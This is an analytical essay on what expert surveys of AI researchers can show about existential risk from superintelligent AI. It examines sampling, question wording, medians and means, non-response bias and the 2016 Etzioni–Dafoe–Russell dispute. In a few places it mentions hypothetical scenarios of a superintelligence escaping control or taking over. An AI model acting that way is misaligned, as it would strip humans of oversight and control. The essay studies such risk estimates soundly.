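# How far expert opinion surveys can support claims about catastrophic risk from superintelligent AI

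## Expert surveys and the claims they are used to support

Since the early 2010s, several research groups have asked AI researchers how their field will affect humanity in the long run and how likely it is to end in disaster. The best-known finding is that the median AI researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sent this questionnaire to researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

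Writers on both sides of the argument over AI risk use such surveys. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, cites the 2023 round, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published his own survey under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

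The 5 percent is evidence of risk only to the extent that AI researchers would answer differently if the true danger were different. If they would say 5 percent whether the danger were large or tiny, perhaps because 5 feels like a suitable number for something dreadful and uncertain, their answer carries no information about the danger.

### What the words and numbers mean

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used it in one of the early expert surveys. Most survey questions, though, concern a lower threshold called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 survey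 rounds, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks that require a human, such as jury service. Müller and Bostrom had used the same label for a less capable machine, one that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

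Whether superintelligence would follow HLMI, and how soon, is a separate forecast. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. AI Impacts asks about it in two ways. One question lists "extremely bad" as a possible long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example; the others ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on methods that the answers don't show how much probability respondents place on literal extinction, so the words "or something similar" in the famous sentence cannot be dropped.

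The 5 percent is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person expects something. A hospital can calculate a 5 percent complication rate from past operations, but no comparable record exists for superintelligent AI. Shendruk (2026) makes this criticism in *Stop trusting the extinction math* of "p(doom)", the AI industry's nickname for a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The example is a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Shendruk is right that such a number isn't based on data of this kind, but that doesn't settle whether it is reasonable. People have to act on uncounted probabilities whenever they face something new. AI Impacts answers this kind of criticism by pointing out that a government that rushes or regulates a technology is already betting on a guess about harms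 and benefits. A subjective probability does need an exact event and a deadline, which are easy to misstate. Shendruk's own paraphrase, for example, changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

Some of the questions also contain an assumption. AI Impacts asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their answers are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one event on the assumption that another happens. With C for catastrophe and H for the arrival of HLMI, the respondent supplies P(C | H), and the overall probability is

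P(C) = P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H).

If a respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, gives HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever arriving, and sees no danger from AI without it, their overall estimate is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent. The questions that mention disempowerment do not assume that HLMI will arrive.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the most general of the 2023 extinction questions, which 1,321 people answered. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. High answers can raise the mean well above the median. For example, if five people answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. If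 the highest answer were 95 percent instead, the mean would rise to 22.2 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

The widely quoted figure of "5 percent or more" draws on three questions about extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of them. One set no time limit, one asked about the next hundred years, and one asked only about catastrophes that result from human inability to control AI. The median answer to each question was 5 or 10 percent. The figure is given as a minimum because a 5 percent risk within a century implies at least a 5 percent risk over all time, and a 5 percent risk from one cause implies at least a 5 percent risk from all causes together.

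### From an answer to a risk

An argument from a survey to a conclusion about catastrophe has five steps:

1. The respondents represent the experts.
2. The question measures what they believe.
3. The summary figure represents their answers.
4. Their beliefs track the truth.
5. The result bears on the claim that someone wants to make.

The choice of respondents can change a survey's result substantially. When researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience's self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and two further years of AI progress.

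Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the way the questions are asked promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. His objection is about measurement, but his refusal removed a sceptical answer from the sample, so it also bears on who the respondents represent.

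The 1,321 answers have a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so reporting only one of these figures is a choice about how to summarize them.

It is harder to tell whether the respondents' beliefs are accurate. Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may also lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape how AI develops. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, identifies respondents' direct knowledge of technical progress as the strength of expert surveys. That knowledge is a better reason to trust their judgments about what machines will be able to do than about how governments, companies and armies will use the machines, and a catastrophe could depend on both.

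An accurate survey answer may still address a different question from the one it is cited for. "Future AI advances causing human extinction" covers both a superintelligence that escapes control and a war made worse by AI weapons. Anyone who cites the figure as the risk from superintelligence has to say how much of it comes from superintelligence.

An objection to one of these steps does not refute the others. If a critic proved that AI researchers predict the future no better than anyone else, the survey would lose most of its value as evidence about catastrophe, but it would still be a good record of what AI researchers think. The sample would be biased if worried people had answered far more often than calm ones, but experts might still be able to judge the danger. Neither objection would show that the danger is small.

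### The surveys since 2012

AI Impacts has company. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists in 2022, and The Generation Lab questioned computer science professors in 2023. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) estimated extinction risks and argued over them. AI Impacts released its most recent round as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey on slowing down frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Surveys that asked only when AI would reach some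 level are left aside here:

| Year | People asked | Number answering | Question in brief | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Conference attendees, Greek AI researchers, 100 highly cited AI authors (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 of 549 | Long-run impact of HLMI "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Mean 18% |
| 2016 | Authors at AI venues (AI Impacts) | 352 | Long-run impact of HLMI "extremely bad" | Median 5% |
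| 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 of 2,652 | Long-run impact of HLMI "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| 2022 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts) | 738 | "Extremely bad" impact; extinction or similar disempowerment | Medians 5% or 10%, by question |
| 2022 | Computational linguists (Michael and colleagues) | 327 of 6,323 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
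| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts (Karger and colleagues) | 88 and 74 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues (AI Impacts) | 2,778 | "Extremely bad" impact; extinction or similar disempowerment | Medians 5% or 10%, by question |
| 2023 | Computer science professors (The Generation Lab) | 216 | Optimism about where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
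| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | Pace and consequences of advanced AI | "Uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" |
| 2026 | AI researchers (Sandle) | — | Slow or stop frontier AI development? | More than half in favour |

The 2019 survey is the closest to a repeat of the AI Impacts questionnaire outside that series. Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from which AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample. Zhang had also worked on the 2016 round. Grace and colleagues give the medians for the long-run impact of HLMI as 20 percent for extremely good, 27 for on balance good, 16 for more or less neutral, 10 for on balance bad and 2 for extremely bad. These add up to 75 rather than 100 because each median is calculated separately. AI Impacts' median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, and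 its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges the lower 2019 result. So the famous sentence is true of every round of the AI Impacts series from 2016 to 2023, but not of a similar question that other researchers put to much the same population.

### Four things a survey might show

People who cite these surveys may be claiming that experts are worried, that the risk is not negligible, that it has a particular size, or that some policy is justified. These claims require very different evidence.

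A survey can show that experts are worried even if they are poor forecasters, provided it has a good sample, a clear question and a fair summary. AI Impacts gives learning about this worry as a main reason to listen to researchers' guesses. It notes that many people had assumed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been a strong reason for the public not to worry. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Respondents were also concerned about risks other than extinction. Of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information was the one most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern, by 86 percent of respondents.

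Showing that the risk is not negligible requires the experts' beliefs to track the truth, but only loosely. If their 5 percent median were ten times too high, the remaining half a percent would still trouble most people. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is about one chance in 260, and an engineer would probably not approve a dam with those odds of failure. What counts as negligible depends on values as much as on forecasting.

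A claim about the size of the risk is much harder to support. "The risk is 5 percent" requires the median answer to be close to the truth, and surveys have produced medians of 0.38, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percent for questions that overlap heavily. AI Impacts, which organised the survey behind the 5 percent figure, sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis. It never asserted that the risk is exactly 5 percent, so refuting that number does not refute its position.

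Choosing a policy requires knowing not only the probability of catastrophe but also what the policy would cost, whether it would reduce the danger, and what else might do so. A survey can ask experts which policies they prefer, as the one Sandle reported did, but a preference for slowing down does not show that slowing down would work. The preference also depends on the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity; 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. MIT Sloan describes a study more relevant to policy, in which 272 participants answered in several rounds (a Delphi study). It put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard tolerability thresholds, which are limits on acceptable risk. Comparing a risk with a limit helps with a policy decision, but expertise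 in AI gives nobody special authority over where the limit should be.

Summaries of expert surveys tend to overstate the answers. According to Time's short profile *Katja Grace*, researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but in the 2023 survey 70 percent thought that society should give such research higher priority than it does. The same respondents read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI will carry out a request literally, even when the person who made it wanted something else. More than half called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

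## The 2016 dispute over what AI researchers believe

In September 2016, MIT Technology Review published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. In it Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, reported how 80 senior AI researchers had answered a single question. A few weeks later the magazine published a response, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, who taught political science at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had himself answered Etzioni's question. They replied that Etzioni had misread the answers. The dispute began with an older survey, which Müller and Bostrom had run in 2012 and 2013.

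### Four groups and one average

Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists, and often critical of large claims about easy progress. The second group came from two Oxford meetings in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means machines with broad, human-like ability. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members are published researchers. The fourth was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, a senior group that included many Americans. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford meetings and hosted the other.

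Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the weaker sense of a machine that can do most jobs. They were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then estimated how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years and within thirty.

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 10 / 50 / 90% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 / 30 years of HLMI |
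|---|---|---|---|
| Theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% / 60% |
| AGI meetings | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% / 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% / 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% / 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% / 75% |

Respondents could also tick "never". About 4 percent thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent, and 16.5 percent thought it would never reach 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 90 percent dates look somewhat earlier than they would if they were included.

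The question about danger came last, in the five-outcome form that AI Impacts later used. The mean answers were:

| Group | Existential catastrophe ("extremely bad") | On balance bad | Neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory conference | 18% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| AGI meetings | 24% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 28% |
| Greek AI association | 6% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
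| Most-cited authors | 8% | 13% | 19% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 18% | 13% | 17% | 28% | 24% |

People usually quote the last row, which Müller and Bostrom describe in their abstract as a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. Among the most-cited authors, the same sum is 21 percent. The gap is wider for existential catastrophe alone. Weighted by group size, the two conference groups gave it an average probability of about 22 percent, and the other two groups about 7 percent. The conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, so the combined figure mostly reflects people who attended Müller and Bostrom's own events. If the Greek association had responded at the same rate as the AGI meetings, that alone would have lowered the average by several points.

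Some of the people who did not answer had strong views. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from the theory conference and the most-cited authors and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group did, not later as one would fear if sceptics had stayed away. But the other 25 still did not answer, and the comparison covered only the dates, so it does not show whether researchers who were relaxed about catastrophe had skipped the survey.

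Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, spends about three pages on these results. He calls the samples small and possibly unrepresentative, and he warns that "one should not read too much into these expert surveys and interviews". He draws what he calls a "weak conclusion" from them: HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and both extremely good outcomes and outcomes as bad as extinction have a significant chance. He also disagrees with his respondents. He thinks they give too little probability to HLMI arriving late, and he expects superintelligence to follow HLMI faster than they do. In their joint paper, Müller and Bostrom are bolder, writing that the experts' opinion "should be reason enough to do research" on the consequences of superintelligence, though they also say that the survey aimed to gauge perceptions, not to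 obtain well-founded predictions.

### From "more than 25 years" to "not a threat"

Etzioni thought that this was thin material for the headlines about killer AI that Bostrom's book had helped to inspire. He wanted the opinion of leading researchers, so he turned to the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title for people with significant and sustained contributions to the field. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on his behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41 percent:

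| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that for 92.5 percent of respondents superintelligence is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In support, he cited comments from the Fellows, one of whom wrote that it would most likely take centuries, "But not never." Forty-four of the 80 respondents gave their names, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, so there is little doubt that he reached prominent people.

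To get from these numbers to his headline, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Of the 80 Fellows, 74 expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
2. Whatever is more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. Whatever is beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat to humanity.
4. So 74 of the 80 Fellows do not think that superintelligence is a threat to humanity.

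Only step 1 comes from the survey. Step 2 labels the period after year 25, a year that matters only because one of the answer categories ended there. Step 3 is a view about which dangers count. Even if that view were correct, step 4 would not follow, because it is about what the Fellows believe, and nobody had asked them whether they accept step 3.

Etzioni claims less in the body of the article than the headline suggests. He grants that surveys "have limited scientific value" and are sensitive to the phrasing of questions and the choice of respondents, and he points out that Bostrom had relied on one too. He lists "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI. He concludes that predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon "are not supported by the available data", and a survey question about dates is the right way to examine that claim. But Bostrom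 had not made such a prediction, and had complained that the experts' dates were too early.

The article's headline became milder at some point. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a 2019 record of the poll, cites the article as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". This is still a claim about threat, based on a survey that did not mention threat.

### Dafoe and Russell on the numbers

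Dafoe and Russell's reply centres on this omission. They observe that Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about the danger, whereas Etzioni had not asked anyone about it. The question was not new. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

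Russell's own answer is the strongest evidence against Etzioni's interpretation. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni counted him among the experts who see no threat, although he was one of the best-known researchers warning of it. Other people also combined long timelines with concern about the risk. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) is by two writers who expected HLMI later than AI scientists tend to but still called for safety research.

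One counterexample is enough to refute the inference, but it doesn't show what the other Fellows thought. If the 20 who answered "never" saw no danger in something they did not expect to exist, the number of Fellows who regarded superintelligence as a threat could be anywhere from 1 (Russell) to 60. Etzioni's data are therefore consistent with almost no one in the field being worried or with three quarters being worried.

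Dafoe and Russell also argue that Etzioni's dates are "entirely consistent" with the ones he meant to correct. A researcher with the median views of the most-cited authors would see a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2050. Etzioni's 25 years end in March 2041, so this researcher would put the chance of HLMI within that period below 50 percent, and the chance of superintelligence, which has to come later, lower still. The researcher would therefore answer Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years". The same researcher could, without contradiction, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 percent, the average for that group, but Etzioni asked only about timing.

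Dafoe and Russell say that more than half of Bostrom's respondents gave dates beyond 25 years for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. For the combined sample, this is true only if the 25 years are counted from the 2012–13 survey. The combined median was 2040, which is just within 25 years of March 2016. For the most-cited authors, who are the natural comparison with AAAI Fellows, the claim holds from either starting point.

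The "never" answers fit the earlier data less well. A quarter of the Fellows chose "never", while only 4 percent of the earlier respondents thought HLMI would never become more likely than not. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, so both results can be true, but no one could have predicted the second from the first. This is the one result in Etzioni's survey that should have made Bostrom's readers pause, because 20 of 80 leading researchers rejected the premise of the discussion. Dafoe and Russell instead remark that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. This works as a joke about headlines, but those experts only named a likely date, which does not mean they think superintelligence must happen.

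### Whether a distant danger is a danger

Dafoe and Russell answer that even if Etzioni was right about the dates, a catastrophe more than 25 years away is still a catastrophe, and that by his logic we should also ignore the worst risks of climate change. They also cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases where the expert was right.

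The comparison with climate change is stronger because it accounts for the time needed to prepare, which Etzioni's horizon leaves out. The two writers for the World Economic Forum expected that making smarter-than-human AI safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If superintelligence is 40 years away and the safety work takes 30, the work has to begin within ten years, even though superintelligence would arrive far beyond that horizon. If the safety work takes five years, there is little harm in waiting. Deciding when to start therefore requires an estimate of how long the preparation takes as well as an arrival date, and neither survey included a question about preparation time.

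Etzioni's considered view seems to have been about priorities. He told Scientific American in an October 2016 interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom over a thousand years or an indefinite future, but that this should not distract people from jobs and weapons systems. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. This position is coherent, and attention is limited. But a person who holds it does think that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, so it is doubtful that Etzioni himself fits his headline's description of the 92.5 percent.

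The interview also shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. Etzioni told Scientific American that he had asked the Fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", but he had asked them about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Somebody who expects human-level AI in 20 years and superintelligence in 40 would have ticked "more than 25 years". Under Etzioni's description, that answer would be misread as a forecast that human-level AI is more than 25 years off.

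### Etzioni's complaint about the samples

Etzioni had charged that Bostrom, in using the older survey, gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and ignored how much of the data came from Greece.

The charge about response rates is false. An endnote in *Superintelligence* lists how many people in each of the four groups were asked and how many answered. Etzioni is partly right about the wording, since the book quotes the definition of HLMI and states the assumption about scientific progress, but paraphrases the questions. The questions appear in full in Bostrom's paper with Müller.

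The charge about Greece is weaker than it sounds. Members of the Greek association gave 26 of the 170 answers, or 15 percent. One can reach 41 percent by adding the Thessaloniki conference, but where a conference meets says little about where its participants come from. More to the point, the Greek researchers were the least alarmed of the four groups, with a mean of 6 percent for existential catastrophe. Without them the combined mean would rise from about 17 percent to about 19. (The paper's table has 18 for the combined mean; the book gives 17.2, which agrees with the group figures weighted by size.)

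A better complaint concerns the makeup of the sample. People at the AGI meetings, who made up 42 percent of it, had committed themselves to the idea that general AI is worth pursuing now. They expected HLMI ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did and gave existential catastrophe three times the probability. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to the book, found a similar pattern in published predictions, where AGI researchers seemed more optimistic than other AI researchers about how soon human-level AI would come. The guide adds that this may reflect better understanding rather than bias. Either way, Etzioni was right that the combined average should not be used to judge what leading AI researchers think.

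Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reports the most-cited researchers' answers separately from the average, on when human-level AI will arrive, how long the step from there to superintelligence will take, and what the long-run impact will be. Etzioni's article names the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association as examples of the groups surveyed, but leaves out the most-cited researchers, the only group that resembles the one he surveyed.

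Dafoe and Russell write that Bostrom surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" effect on humanity. They don't mention that only 29 of the hundred responded, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. Even if those 29 were a random sample of the hundred, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. The figure also combines two answers, "on balance bad" and "existential catastrophe", so it would include a researcher who feared mass unemployment but gave extinction no chance. It is sound evidence that some eminent researchers took the danger seriously, but it can't show that most of them did.

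Dafoe and Russell's reply is titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", but AI Impacts lists it as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". The title with "We" is easier to defend because Dafoe and Russell could vouch for their own worry.

Etzioni's survey had the better sample, with more leading researchers and a higher response rate than Müller and Bostrom's, but its single question was much worse. Etzioni's Fellows had to choose one answer, so someone who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance. Müller and Bostrom asked for probabilities and let people spread them over good and bad outcomes. Etzioni's remark that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI" therefore doesn't apply to their survey,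 in which the most-cited researchers gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 60 percent.

### What Etzioni conceded

Etzioni's response appeared beneath the reply on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He defended his survey, writing that scientists need to judge statements about the risk of AI by data and that his article had "offered unique data on this topic". He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

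Etzioni did not explain how a question about dates yields data about risk. He also did not withdraw the claim about missing response rates, though Dafoe and Russell had not raised it in their reply. They had also said that Bostrom's case does not rest on surveys, and Etzioni did not respond to that.

The obvious remedy was to ask a larger group of researchers about both timelines and risk, and Dafoe was already working on such a survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which he helped to run, came out in December 2016. Its median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field sees no threat. That figure is lower than the 8 percent mean among the most-cited authors Bostrom surveyed, although a median and a mean are not directly comparable.

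## Who is asked and who answers

Etzioni found his experts among the Fellows of a learned society, and Müller and Bostrom found most of theirs at conferences. AI Impacts selects experts by publication record. For the 2023 round, an expert was anyone who had published in the previous year at one of six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Because the rule selects for recent activity rather than eminence, it includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper but not a famous professor who published nothing at those venues that year.

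### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses. Of the people contacted at those addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question. Another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing.

Recruitment took less than three weeks in October 2023 and began with a note announcing the survey. AI Impacts then ran a pilot on a tenth of the addresses, offering half the recipients $50 (or an equivalent donation to charity) and the other half nothing. The half offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the rest of the pilot group. At least four reminders followed. The survey took about 16 minutes to complete. The invitation described the survey's subject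 as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds.

To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. Everyone received the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which 2,704 people answered. Each person also received one of the three extinction questions, which drew 1,321, 661 and 655 answers. AI Impacts has explained that these numbers are smaller because of the random assignment, not because people skipped the question. The assignment only increases chance error, which is about 4 percentage points either way even with 661 answers. But this margin assumes that the people who answered are a random sample of those invited, when in fact they chose whether to take part.

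The 2024 round was very similar in design. AI Impacts released its results, from 1,580 respondents, after October 2025. Grace has mentioned in passing that the invitations went to tens of thousands of people. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 8 percent answered, about half the 2023 rate, so a defence of the 2023 sample does not necessarily apply to the 2024 one. The dispute over who answers has mostly concerned the 2023 round.

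### What a response rate of 15 percent allows

The most common objection is that the 15 percent response rate is too low. A commenter called lilly raised it within hours of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post announcing the results on an effective altruism forum. Lilly argued that researchers who see little danger may not have bothered to open the survey. This would be non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Lilly pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 percent.

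AI Impacts replies that 15 percent is normal or high for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. This is a fair defence of the organisers' diligence, but it doesn't show that the answers are unbiased, because the other large surveys may be biased too.

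This report's own calculation from the published figures shows how much bias nonresponse could cause. Researchers count as "worried" here if they give at least a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. Of those invited, 15 percent responded, and 58 percent of respondents were worried, which is 8.7 percent of everyone invited. Without assumptions about nonrespondents, the true share of worried researchers among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8.7 percent, if no nonrespondents were worried, to 93.7 percent (8.7 plus 85), if all of them were.

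Both extremes would require a bizarre pattern of response, so it helps to ask how strong the pattern would have to be for a given error. Let *p* be the share of worried people among respondents, *q* their share among everyone invited, and *k* the number of times more likely a worried person was to respond than an unworried one. Then

p / (1 − p) = k × q / (1 − q).

Among respondents, the odds of being worried are 58 to 42, or about 1.38. If only 25 percent of everyone invited were worried, the odds in the whole group would be 25 to 75, or about 0.33. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *k* of about 4.1. To produce that ratio, 35 percent of the worried researchers would have had to respond, compared with only 8 percent of the others.

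| Worried researchers' likelihood of responding, relative to others | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the others | True share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 12% | 24% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 58% |
| 1.4 times | 17% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 times | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| 3 times | 28% | 9% | 32% |
| 4.1 times | 35% | 8% | 25% |

The table shows that the claim "Many AI researchers think there is a real chance of disaster" is hard to overturn. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, almost a third of the field would still be worried. The claim that the median researcher gives at least a 5 percent chance is much more fragile. It is true only if at least half of researchers are worried, so it fails once worried researchers are about 1.4 times as likely to respond. Response rates of 17 percent among worried researchers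 and 12 percent among the rest would be enough, and outsiders would not notice the difference. A different mix of respondents could therefore explain, by itself, the lower median of 2 percent in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar estimate in the discussion under Grace's post. Roughly 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If worried people had been three times as likely to answer, the true figure would be about 20 percent. Christiano found a threefold effect implausible, and even a twofold one surprising, because people had seen little more than an invitation about progress in AI when they decided whether to answer. If one loosely related opinion could double a person's chance of answering, many other opinions should have effects just as large, and it is hard to see how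 they all could. The organisers had found that response rates differed between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, by a factor of at most about 1.5. Christiano took this as a reasonable guess for opinions too, and concluded that the true figure might be 30 or 50 percent.

That seems about right, and it is a stronger reply than the comparison with other surveys because it estimates the size of the bias. But a factor of 1.5 would bring the median below 5 percent. Christiano was defending the claim that many researchers are concerned, and his argument does not support the most quoted number.

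### People who start and people who leave

Few sceptical respondents can have quit the 2023 AI Impacts survey when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95 percent of the people who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculates the worst case, in which the 5 percent who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample and those who then skipped the extinction question were the least worried of the rest. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5 percent, the same as the reported median.

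A worst-case calculation would be far less reassuring for the previous round, in 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73 percent) finished the survey, according to Grace and colleagues. The others may have left for mundane reasons, such as the survey's length.

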